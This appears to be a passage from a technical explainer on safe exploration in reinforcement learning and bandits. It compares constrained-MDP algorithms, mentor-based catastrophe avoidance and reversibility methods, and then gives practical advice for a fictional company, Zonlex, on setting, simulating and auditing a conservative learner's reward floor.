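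In a constrained MDP, each action produces a cost as well as a reward, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected cost per episode is at most a limit τ. If Zonlex counts each unwanted purchase as a cost of 1 and sets τ to 0.05 per visit, the new page's expected cost of 0.2 exceeds the limit, however much the page earns.

A guarantee of "zero violation" can cover every policy that the learner tries or only the one it ends up with. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), it covers only the policy that the algorithm returns. Finding such a policy takes on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes for S states, A actions and H steps per episode, where ε is the permitted loss of reward and ζ measures how much room the limit leaves. If the returned policy may exceed the limit by ε, on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes are enough. With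 ten-step episodes and ζ = 1, zero violation therefore takes about 100 times as many episodes.

Some algorithms do limit violations during learning, but they count them in different ways. Suppose the limit on expected harm is 1 per episode, and four episodes have expected harms of 0, 2, 0 and 2. If episodes below the limit can offset those above it, the total violation is 0; otherwise it is 2. An algorithm that permits no violation would have to avoid both episodes above the limit.

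Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, list earlier algorithms whose total violation may grow with the square root of the number of episodes K. They propose two algorithms that do better. One of these, OptPess-PrimalDual, penalizes the learner for each unit of cost and adjusts the penalty according to how the estimated cost compares with the limit. It also aims below the limit by a small margin that shrinks over time. Its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs, but episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it in that total.

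The constant is also very large. For ten-step episodes, five states, four actions and a safe policy whose cost is 1 below the limit, its main term is about 50 million, ignoring numerical factors and logarithms. An episode can exceed the limit by at most 10, so the bound does not restrict violations in the first five million episodes.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the other algorithm, OptPess-LP, stays within the cost limit in every episode. It needs a known policy whose cost c₀ is strictly below that limit.

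1. The learner estimates the cost of every action and adds an allowance for uncertainty, which gives a pessimistic cost.
2. It follows the known safe policy until that policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and τ.
3. From then on, it considers all policies whose pessimistic cost is at most τ and follows the one with the highest optimistic reward.

Regret grows with √K, multiplied by a factor that includes 1/(τ − c₀), so a safe policy close to the limit slows learning. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, OptPess-LP never stopped following the safe policy, which its formulas may explain. For example, a problem might have three-step episodes, four states, two actions, a difference of 0.5 between c₀ and τ, a failure probability of 5% and a run of a million episodes. Even if the safe policy visits only one state at each step and all estimates are accurate, the learner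 must follow that policy for about 590,000 episodes before it is allowed to explore.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the zero-violation guarantee to problems with too many states to list, if rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features. The learner follows the known safe policy only while its estimates are too uncertain to confirm that the policy is safe. In the bandit case, the number of such rounds provably grows only logarithmically with the length of the run.

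The regret bound still contains a factor of 1/ξ, where ξ is the safe policy's distance from the limit. Kitamura and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can remove this factor from the term that grows with √K. StepMix does so when the limit applies to the reward itself, but when the limit applies to a separate cost, the learner must estimate that cost as well as the reward.

All these limits apply to whole episodes. That works for a drone's battery, because brief high consumption does no harm if the drone lands with charge left, but not for a car that must keep a safe distance at every moment. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, therefore limit the mean cost of each step, so that a low cost at one step cannot offset a high cost at another.

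The SVAE algorithm assumes that a safe policy exists from the starting state but does not need to be given one. It keeps every action that might still be safe and drops an action once the data indicate that it is unsafe. It therefore exceeds the limit while learning which actions are unsafe. The total excess is at most on the order of H√(SAK), ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with K. If unsafe actions exceed the limit by a fixed margin, the total grows only as a power of the logarithm of K.

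Counting violations without letting overly cautious episodes offset them can change which algorithm looks better. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) compares methods on a quadrotor benchmark and a building benchmark, with ten runs each. The competing methods start by giving the cost no weight, so they exceed the limit at first. Their weight then swings about three times as widely as the proposed method's, and their policies cross the limit about four times as often on the quadrotor and nine times as often on the building. An average over episodes could hide much of this because it allows such offsetting.

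A constrained MDP limits only the costs that someone chose to measure. If Zonlex counts unwanted purchases but not visitors' loss of trust, the constraint does not stop the learner from damaging trust. The algorithm by Liu and colleagues also assumes that the learner receives a noisy cost right after each action, but a customer may not notice an unwanted purchase until weeks later.

### A small risk in every round

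Even a harm that the reward does measure can barely change the average. Suppose a page earns 0.6 per visit, except that each visit has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exposing the customer database and earning nothing. The mean reward is 0.5994, far above the floor of 0.45 per round, but the chance of at least one leak over 1,000 visits is 63%.

Zonlex could count a leak as a large negative reward. But with a leak rate of 1 in 1,000, a reward of −100 lowers the page's mean only to about 0.50, and the penalty would have to exceed 149 to bring it below 0.45. The learner would probably also detect the problem too late. In the earlier illustration of Conservative UCB, an arm with an average of 0.6 needed 142 tries before its lower bound rose above zero. There is an 87% chance that none of these tries causes a leak, in which case the page still averages about 0.6 and appears safe. The confidence bounds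 would also be invalid, because they assume nonnegative means and moderate noise.

A limit on mean cost has the same weakness. If a leak has a cost of 1, the page's mean cost is 0.001 a visit, well within a limit of 0.05. Zuo and colleagues' definition of a safe action is stricter in one respect, because every state that the action might lead to, however unlikely, must itself offer a safe action. If the designer models a leak as a state with no safe action, the page is unsafe at any leak rate. However, SVAE learns from observation where actions lead, so it cannot exclude the page on these grounds until a leak has happened.

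Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, change the learner's objective to the product of its payoffs across rounds. Each payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far, so the product is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. With a 1% risk of catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds, the average payoff is 0.99, but the product is about 2 · 10⁻⁴⁴.

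Such a learner would meet the usual goal in learning theory, which is for the average loss per round to shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. A risk of 1/√T in each of T rounds meets that goal, and for 10,000 rounds this is the 1% above. Plaut and colleagues require the total extra risk, compared with that of a human mentor, to shrink towards zero, so the average extra risk per round must fall faster than 1/T.

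The learner cannot estimate these payoffs by trial, because it sees only whether a catastrophe occurred, and even one is unacceptable. It has to learn from the mentor instead. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is not enough in general, because for any algorithm that asks the mentor for help in only a shrinking share of rounds, there are problems in which the mentor never fails and the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

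Their positive result also requires the mentor's rule to belong to a class that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. For example, the mentor may be an operator who shuts a valve whenever the pressure exceeds a fixed threshold unknown to the learner. This rule qualifies as long as the pressures that occur are not too concentrated. The total extra risk and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question then both approach zero as the run gets longer.

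### One step into a trap

Some losses continue for the rest of the run. Suppose a learner has followed a baseline with a mean of 0.5 for 1,000 rounds at a tolerance of 10%, so its budget is 50. In round 1,001 it tries an action that earns nothing and permanently traps it in a state where every action earns nothing.

| Round | Total expected reward | Floor | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 50 |
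| 1,001 | 500 | 450.45 | 49.55 |
| 1,111 | 500 | 499.95 | 0.05 |
| 1,112 | 500 | 500.40 | −0.40 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 900 | −400 |

A bandit test easily permits the action that leads into the trap, because it treats a worthless choice as reducing the budget by only 0.45. The learner stays above the floor for 111 rounds in the trap, then falls below it and cannot recover, because every policy earns zero there. Playing the baseline for longer beforehand only delays the breach, by one round for every nine extra baseline rounds. Garcelon and colleagues avoid this problem in CUCRL2 by assuming ergodicity.

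If the trap is unlikely, the learner may never break the floor. Suppose the action leads to the trap with 1% probability and otherwise changes nothing. The expected reward per round on the baseline is then 0.495 from that point on. The floor for MDPs weights each state by its probability, so the learner can meet it forever. The learner could take this risk ten times, because 0.5 · 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.452, which is still above the 0.45 required by a 10% tolerance. It would then have a 9.6% chance of being in the trap. In this example, a 10% tolerance permits roughly a 10% chance of losing all future reward.

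### Exploring only where return is possible

One remedy is to explore only states from which the learner can return. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) compares this to a skier avoiding a valley that has no lift. The paper defines a policy as safe if a learner recalled at a random time can return to its home state with at least a chosen probability. Suppose the learner believes that the action in the example has a 1% chance of leading to the trap. A required return probability of 99.9% would rule out the action regardless of the budget, while 95% would permit it.

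The learner needs a belief about how actions change the state, in the form of probabilities over possible MDPs. A single return policy has to work well enough across all of them. Suppose the learner is sure that a state has a way back but thinks it equally likely to be up or to the left. Going to that state is unsafe, because the learner wouldn't know which way to turn.

Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is quick to check. They replace the possible MDPs with one average MDP and subtract a correction for how much the possibilities differ. For example, suppose the learner considers two MDPs equally likely, and an action always leads home in one and always leads to a trap in the other. The average MDP gives a return probability of 0.5, and the correction subtracts 0.5, so the learner treats the probability of returning as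 zero.

This caution keeps the guarantee valid but may leave safe areas unexplored. In experiments that included a map of Martian terrain, the method still explored better than standard methods, which got stuck. It handled grids of up to 50 by 100 squares.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combine a way back with a safety limit for every state. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, extends SafeOpt to problems in which the learner has to travel to a state before it can measure anything there. It repeats these steps:

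1. It certifies states with the same smoothness rule as SafeOpt.
2. Of these, it keeps the states that it can reach from the current set in one step and from which a path through certified states leads back.
3. It picks the most uncertain state whose measurement could help to certify others.
4. It travels there along the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates its estimates.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it has also explored the largest region that any algorithm could certify as safe from the same starting set, up to a chosen accuracy.

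Turchetta and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a rover on 120 by 70 metres of Martian surface, which included a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety limit at 25. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and stayed out of the crater. A version that respected the slope limit but did not check that it could return soon got stuck. Another version planned its way back but ignored the slope limit. It crossed the crater's rim and attempted a climb that was too steep. The experiment's fixed confidence width was chosen for safety in each iteration, which is weaker than the theorem's guarantee for the whole run.

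SafeMDP assumes that the learner knows exactly where every action leads, so the learner would already know that there is no way back from the action in the trap example. The method is useful when a known return path may turn out to be unsafe, as with a slope of unknown steepness.

Zuo and colleagues do not use the map, and they require the learner to have a safe way to continue rather than a way back. The learner may have to enter a dead end to discover it, which is tolerable only because each episode ends and the next starts afresh.

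### Asking before an unfamiliar step

Sometimes the learner has neither a map nor resets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't know in advance which is which. Trying either action risks permanently low reward, and no algorithm can avoid that risk without outside information. Some theories avoid the difficulty by comparing the learner only with what is still achievable from its current state, so a learner stuck with low reward forever counts as performing perfectly.

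Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner with a mentor who starts in the same state and follows a separate path. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner doesn't, regret grows at every later step. Their algorithm combines an ordinary learning method with a test for unfamiliar states.

1. The learning method proposes an action for the current state.
2. The learner measures the distance to the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action.
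3. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the learner asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. It occasionally asks the mentor in familiar states too, to improve later proposals.

This relies on an assumption called local generalisation, which also underlies the 2024 result. Under it, an action that the mentor chose in one state is nearly as good in a similar state as the mentor's own choice there, and the difference is at most proportional to the distance between the states. The learner doesn't need to know the constant of proportionality.

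The proof bounds the total chance that the learner's mistakes take it off the mentor's path, then converts that bound into a bound on lost reward. For example, if that chance is 3% over a million steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected loss from ending up in worse states is at most 30,000, or an average of 0.03 per step. This holds even if the learner can never recover.

If n numbers describe each state, the regret and the number of questions over T steps are both at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The next table gives this bound for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

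| Numbers that describe a state | Order of the bound on questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 534,000 |

When a state is described by ten numbers, the bound allows the learner to ask the mentor for help in more than half of all steps. The paper acknowledges that the bounds are weak when states are complex and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also depends on measuring distances perfectly, although recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is an open problem. The mentor must always be available and can be wrong, and the learner may well follow a mentor who walks into the trap.

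If the mentor followed the baseline, this guarantee would be related to the reward floor, because the regret bound would limit the expected loss against the baseline, even in an MDP with traps. With one number per state, a mean reward of 0.5 and a tolerance of 10%, the bound falls below the permitted loss after about 160,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Including the logarithm raises this to about 60 billion steps. Even then, the bound applies only at the end of the run and only to the average over possible runs, so it would not replace a floor in every round.

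### What each method protects

The table compares the guarantees.

| Method | What it protects | What the user must have beforehand | Protection during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward floor | Total expected reward relative to a baseline | A baseline; in an MDP, resets or ergodicity | In every round or episode, with high probability |
| OptPess-LP; Kitamura and colleagues | Expected cost of each episode | A cost signal, a strictly safe policy, resets | In every episode, with high probability |
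| OptPess-PrimalDual | Total expected cost over all episodes | A cost signal, the cost of some strictly safe policy, resets | Single episodes may exceed the limit; total excess stays below a constant |
| SVAE | Mean cost of each step, and a safe continuation | A cost signal, a starting state with some safe policy, resets | Steps may exceed the limit; total excess grows at most with √K |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Ability to return home | A correct belief about possible dynamics | With the chosen return probability |
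| SafeMDP | Safety of every visited state, and a way back | Exact dynamics, a smoothness constant, a safe starting set | In every step, with high probability |
| Asking for help | Reward close to the mentor's, despite irreversible errors | An available mentor, a learnable class of rules, a distance measure | On average over runs, up to the regret bound |

Of the other methods, only the mentor-based one guarantees a minimum income relative to the baseline, and only in the limited sense above. Zonlex could earn far less than before even if OptPess-LP kept costs within the limit. A rover that does no useful work can satisfy Moldovan and Abbeel's condition, and so can a robot that knocks over a shelf on its way home.

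A learner can apply several tests and explore only when a step passes all of them. The baseline then has to pass the other tests too, because the learner falls back on it whenever the budget is too low. Suppose Zonlex's old page already leads 8% of visitors to buy something they didn't want, and the new limit is 5%. When the budget is empty, the learner has to show the old page to be sure of meeting the reward floor, but that page exceeds the 5% limit. Unless the learner has already certified another page on both reward and unwanted purchases, it has no choice that is sure to meet both limits.

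## Setting the floor and checking that it held

A conservative learner can pass every budget test while Zonlex loses more than it agreed to, because the tests depend on numbers that people supply. Before the run, the company must choose an outcome and a baseline, estimate the baseline's mean, and set the tolerance, the failure probability and the noise scale. It should then simulate the run, and check the real one while it is in progress.

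### The outcome and the baseline

The floor protects only the reward, so the reward should measure the outcome the company most needs to protect. That outcome is often delayed. Zonlex may care about subscriptions but see only clicks on the day of the visit, and a floor on clicks does little to protect subscriptions if the pages that attract clicks discourage people from subscribing.

*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in push notifications sent by Thumbtack, an online marketplace. Users with a stronger same-day signal were more likely to convert later, for instance by making a booking. But the messages with the strongest same-day signal tended to have the lowest conversion rates, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 across five messages. Five messages are too few to be conclusive, but in a simulated version the correlation was +0.77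 across users and −1 across arms, and the arm with the best quick signal did 67% worse than the best arm. Before using a quick signal for the floor, a company should therefore compare the arms' averages on both the quick signal and the later outcome in an earlier randomised test.

Zonlex also has to decide whether gains for some visitors may offset losses for others. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019) covers this choice for video uploads at Facebook, where higher quality makes an upload more likely to fail. A floor on total reliability could let high-quality uploads fail more often while low-quality ones stayed the same, so Daulton, Singh and colleagues set a limit for each upload. In their simulation, a learner with a running floor ended up breaking the per-choice limit more than 40% of the time at the larger tolerances.

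The baseline should be something the company can switch back to at any moment, such as a frozen copy of the existing page. If engineers keep improving that page during the run, its recorded mean goes out of date.

### Estimating the baseline's mean

Suppose the baseline's true mean is 0.5 but Zonlex records 0.45. At a tolerance of 10%, the learner then uses a floor of 0.405, which is 19% below the true mean. The learner also credits its baseline rounds with too little reward, which partly makes up for the low floor. If b is the recorded mean, μ₀ the true mean and f the share of rounds on the baseline, the test guarantees an average reward of at least

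(1 − α)b + f(μ₀ − b).

The table gives the largest loss that Conservative UCB's test permits against a true mean of 0.5.

| Share of rounds on the baseline | Recorded mean 0.45 | Recorded mean 0.5 | Recorded mean 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 14% | 10% | 6% |
| 10% | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| Close to 0 | 19% | 10% | 1% |

The error does no harm at first, when the learner plays nine baseline rounds for every try, but it matters more as the learner plays the baseline less often. Recording too high a mean doesn't risk breaching the floor, but it slows learning. It can also make the learner miss a good arm, since a learner with a recorded baseline of 0.55 will eventually reject a page that earns 0.53.

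A smaller tolerance needs a more precise estimate of the mean. Recording the mean 1% too low turns a 10% tolerance into 10.9%, but nearly doubles a 1% tolerance.

Even a company with plenty of past data may not know the mean precisely. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a mean of 0.5, about 38,400 independent visits give a 95% margin of 1% of the mean. But visits on the same day share the weather, the news and any site faults. If the true daily mean varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, thirty days of data leave a margin of about 3.6%, however many visits there were.

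Zonlex can therefore enter the upper end of its interval as the baseline's mean, or use the version of the algorithm that estimates the mean during the run. It should also keep a random share of visitors on the old page throughout. Good and bad days affect this control group and the learner's visitors alike, so most of the daily variation cancels when the two groups are compared. If the control group's average stays above the recorded mean by more than chance would explain, the floor is too low.

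### Tolerance and error probability

The tolerance should come from the company's accounts. If Zonlex can do without 2,000 clicks over 100,000 visits, and the old page would get 50,000 clicks, the tolerance is 4%. After the first 1,000 visits, the running floor allows a shortfall of only 20 clicks.

If the company has savings, it can also give the learner a starting budget. Cheng includes this budget in the floor as a reserve, a fixed amount by which the learner may fall short at any time. With a reserve of 45 clicks and a floor that rises by 0.45 a round, Zonlex could show new pages on the first 100 visits, even if they got no clicks. The reserve adds to the permitted loss, so the company needs the money to cover it.

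Reducing the error probability δ slows exploration much less than reducing the tolerance. In the earlier example with four new arms and a noise scale of 1, the lower bound of an arm that averages 0.6 rises above zero after 102 tries if δ is 5%, and after 142 if δ is 0.01%. Cutting the tolerance from 10% to 1% instead raises the number of fallbacks per worthless try from 9 to 99. A company that runs 20 learners at δ = 5% should be prepared for one of them to break its floor, so a smaller δ is usually worth the extra tries. However, δ covers only bad luck in the rewards, not a wrong baseline, noise scale or reward model.

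### The noise scale

For clicks, the noise scale of 0.5 used earlier is safe, but setting the scale too low can invalidate the guarantee almost immediately. Suppose Zonlex sets it to 0.1, with four new pages and δ = 0.01%. After one try, the simple interval extends only 0.46 on either side of the reward, so a click gives a lower bound of 0.54. If all four pages have a mean of 0.4, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets a click on its first try, which puts its lower bound above its true mean.

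If the rewards from one arm have a standard deviation clearly above the noise scale, the scale is too low. A smaller standard deviation does not prove that the scale is high enough. For example, a page that brings in a $1,000 order once in 1,000 visits and nothing otherwise has a standard deviation of about $32 but needs a noise scale of about $269. Zonlex could cap each order at $200 and use a scale of $100, but the floor would then protect only capped revenue.

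### A reward model of the wrong form

A learner that predicts rewards from features can be confidently wrong about some arms. In the earlier example, the plain page earns 0.4, and a photo or a discount alone adds 0.1. Suppose the two clash, so the page with both earns only 0.42. With equal amounts of data on all four pages, a linear model estimates 0.465 for the page with both, and more data in the same proportions does not correct the error. Each round on that page appears to add 0.015 to the budget but actually subtracts 0.03.

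This appears in the logs as a steady difference between predicted and actual rewards. After 1,000 visits to the page, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.016, well below the 0.045 here. Zonlex can then add a feature for the combination or estimate the page's mean separately.

If the learner counts each past round at its predicted reward, its running total is 45 too high after 1,000 visits. The test of Garcelon and colleagues instead uses the rewards actually received in past exploring rounds, so a wrong prediction affects only the next try. The test does not correct a wrong prediction of what the baseline would have earned, and that error affects the floor in every round.

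*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) measures such misfit by the model's largest error, and its regret bound has an extra term that grows with that error. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) finds that, under a wrong model, even a standard bandit algorithm's policy may never converge, and the usual confidence intervals computed from its data can then be invalid. Both papers study ordinary bandits, and neither gives numbers for a reward floor.

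### Trying it out in simulation

Zonlex can simulate how its chosen numbers work together before any visitor is affected. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) proposes ranking candidate learners on the logs of past A/B tests, then running the selected ones in a simulator where the true reward probabilities are known.

For a conservative learner, the simulation should include a case where every new page is bad, since the floor matters most there. It should also include wrong inputs, such as a recorded mean of 0.45 when the simulated page earns 0.5. If the learner breaks the true floor in those runs, Zonlex can give the algorithm a stricter tolerance than the one Zonlex wants to guarantee. For example, if the recorded mean may be 2% too low, an internal tolerance of 8.2% still keeps the learner within a true tolerance of 10%.

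Confirming that a failure probability is small takes many runs. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

### Delayed rewards

The learner may have to wait for its rewards. Suppose Zonlex has 1,000 visits a day and subscriptions take 14 days to arrive. At a tolerance of 10%, the learner can make about 1,400 tries before it sees the result of the first one, though about a hundred might have been enough to judge a page. The floor still holds if the learner counts the reward from each pending try as zero.

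Treating early rewards as final is more dangerous. Suppose a page earns 0.6 per visit in orders, but customers later return a third of them, leaving 0.4. A learner that shows this page to all 1,000 daily visitors falls another 50 below its permitted level each day. If the returns take 30 days to appear in the data, the learner could be 1,500 below by then. To detect this, Zonlex can recompute the average for the same week of visits at later dates. If the average keeps changing, the learner should wait for the final figure.

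In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the period without feedback was as long as the delay, and with a 14-day delay the learner did not converge within 60 days. They advise companies to plan for the delay, the time to collect enough data, and the time the final outcome takes to mature. More traffic shortens only the time to collect data.

### Drift in the pages or the visitors

If the old page's mean rises from 0.5 to 0.6 before Christmas and Zonlex leaves the floor at 0.45, the floor permits a loss of 25%. Zonlex will see the rise in the control group's average and can recalculate each week's floor from that average plus a margin for chance.

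Drift in a new page is less of a threat to the floor. Suppose a page earns 0.6 per visit for 1,000 visits and then drops to 0.3. A learner that averages over all its tries still has the right total for past visits and is wrong only about the next one. But it may be slow to notice that it should switch to another page, so many methods for drifting rewards give less weight to old data. This causes errors if the learner also uses the recent estimate to value old rounds. If a page earned 0.3 per visit for 1,000 visits and has earned 0.6 since, valuing the early visits at 0.6 overstates the total by 300. The learner should use recent data to choose its next page but keep a full account of past rewards.

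A change in who visits the site can move every page's mean at once, for example when an advertising campaign brings in people who have never heard of the company. Signs of such a change are a different mix of visitors, such as a new share on mobile phones, and averages that move together in the control group and the learner's group. A floor based on the current control group adjusts to such a change.

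Das, Radji and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation*, address both drift and a limit relative to a control group. Their algorithm, Dri-MED, discounts old data and sets the limit for each decision from an upper bound on the baseline's reward. They simulated ten users, five arms and 1,000 episodes, and averaged the results over 128 runs. Dri-MED's rate of violations fell to zero after an initial period of exploration, while the other algorithms, which had no safety constraint, kept violating the limit. Only the noise drifted and the arms' means stayed fixed, so the results are weak evidence of how Dri-MED would handle a seasonal change in what the pages earn.

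*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) and *Bandits in Flux* (2026) allow the means to change, but they limit a separate cost. Their guarantees weaken as the environment changes more. Cheng's experiments used a running floor but did not include drift.

### Auditing the run

The learner's own budget figure cannot serve as the audit, because it contains the same errors as the test. For an independent check, Zonlex needs the average reward r of the learner's visitors and the average c of the control group. The floor held on average if r − (1 − α)c is at least zero. With group sizes n₁ and n₂ and a standard deviation σ for single rewards, the standard error of this difference is

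σ · √(1/n₁ + (1 − α)²/n₂).

Suppose the learner's visitors average 0.47 clicks, the control group averages 0.5 and the tolerance is 10%. The floor is then 0.45, and the learner is 0.02 above it. With 95,000 visitors in the learner's group, 5,000 in the control group and a σ of 0.5, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0066. The one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.009, which is above zero, so the run passes. With a tenth as many visitors in each group, the lower limit is −0.014 and the audit is inconclusive. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the control group. Keeping 5,000 visitors on the old page gives up 500 clicks if the best page averages 0.1 more clicks per visitor.

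The fallback rounds make a poor control group because they cluster early in the run. Comparing them with later rounds mixes the effect of the pages with the effect of the season.

Zonlex should also check the size of the control group. If the system assigns 5% of 100,000 visitors at random, the count will usually be within about 140 of 5,000. If the count is 4,600, the assignment or the logging is probably faulty, which would make the comparison unreliable. If the company repeats the audit every day for a month, it can divide the permitted 5% error by 30 to limit false results from the repeated checks.

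An audit cannot confirm that the floor held in the first few hundred rounds. Even after 1,000 visits, the control group has only 50 people and the standard error is about 0.066, or 15% of the floor. The company has to rely on the algorithm's assumptions for those early rounds.

### Compared with a fixed-share A/B test

*Designing for the Next Click* (2026) reports a live test of a bandit that ordered the rows of products on a shopping page. For almost two weeks, 15% of visitors saw the bandit's ordering and another 15% saw a fixed ordering. Even an ordering that earned no reward would therefore have reduced the page's total reward by at most about 15%. The bandit matched or beat the fixed ordering on every commercial measure.

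A fixed share gives this protection without requiring a baseline mean, a noise scale or a reward model, as long as rewards can't be negative. It also explores as fast as a conservative learner at the start. With a tolerance of 10%, Conservative UCB initially tries new pages in one round out of ten, the same as giving them 10% of the traffic. The conservative learner gains an advantage only once its lower bounds rise and allow it to explore more.

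An A/B test that gives four new pages 2.5% of traffic each needs about 7,800 visits to detect a difference of 0.1 from the old page, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. For a difference of 0.01, it needs about 780,000. A company with a few candidates and large expected differences can therefore just run an A/B test. A conservative learner is more useful when there are many candidates or new ones keep arriving.

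Zonlex can also limit the learner to a fixed share of traffic. If the learner controls 20% of traffic with a tolerance of 10%, the whole site loses at most 2% while the floor holds, and at most 20% if every input is wrong. The company can increase the share after each successful audit.

### Checking a policy on logged data

A company can also learn a new policy from old logs and release it only if it seems at least as good as the baseline. No visitor sees the policy during learning, but the logs must contain suitable data, such as records from a randomised test. Importance weighting can then estimate the new policy's value, though not very precisely, because only some of the records match the policy's choices. If the test showed five pages equally often, a policy that picks one page for each visitor matches about a fifth of the records. *Designing for the Next Click* calls offline comparison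 of bandit algorithms "inherently infeasible" because logs show only the results of the choices actually made. That is true for Zonlex if it has only ever shown one page.

A narrow confidence interval can be wrong. Lee and colleagues used about 10,000 records from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion retailer, to estimate the click rate of a policy whose true rate was known to be 0.00420. A method that relied entirely on a reward model gave a 95% interval from 0.00438 to 0.00474, so even the lower end was too high. Importance weighting gave an interval about 20 times as wide, but it contained the true rate.

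In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) train a policy that copies the baseline, the policy that produced the logs, wherever the logs leave too much uncertainty. This gives a performance guarantee relative to the baseline. They tested the method on a grid world, random MDPs and a navigation task. In some fields, people make the decisions and nobody has written down the baseline policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates it from the logs and reports little loss of performance.

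An offline method of this kind copies the baseline on untried pages, so it can't detect that one of them is excellent. A conservative learner can try such a page, but it gives up some reward to do so. Zonlex could use old logs to discard bad candidates and then let the learner explore the rest.

### Evidence from real systems

Most of the evidence for running reward floors comes from simulations. The tests with real data described earlier used joke ratings and classification datasets, and no live users responded to the learner's choices. None of the studies of running floors discussed so far documents a deployment.

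The live test by Lee and colleagues used an ordinary bandit with five messages and gave 10% of users a random message. The main business result did not improve, which they attribute to the messages being nearly equally good for most of the users who converted. Data from the random 10% still showed that a one-day signal would have favoured messages whose results after 25 days were middling or poor.

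The closest documented case to a conservative bandit in live use is the video upload system of Daulton and colleagues, which handled millions of uploads a day. The learner chose among four video qualities and had to keep each upload's chance of success at or above 1 − α times what it would have been under the existing policy. It used a model drawn at random from those that fitted the data to check this limit, with no proof that the limit would hold.

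They used a series of A/B tests to choose the tolerance, between 0 and 6%, and the reward for each quality together. When the tolerance was close to zero, reliability did not fall, whatever the reward for high quality. Every version without the constraint made uploads less reliable, while many versions with it improved both quality and reliability. But the tests measured average reliability, so they do not show whether the learner stayed within the limit for each upload.
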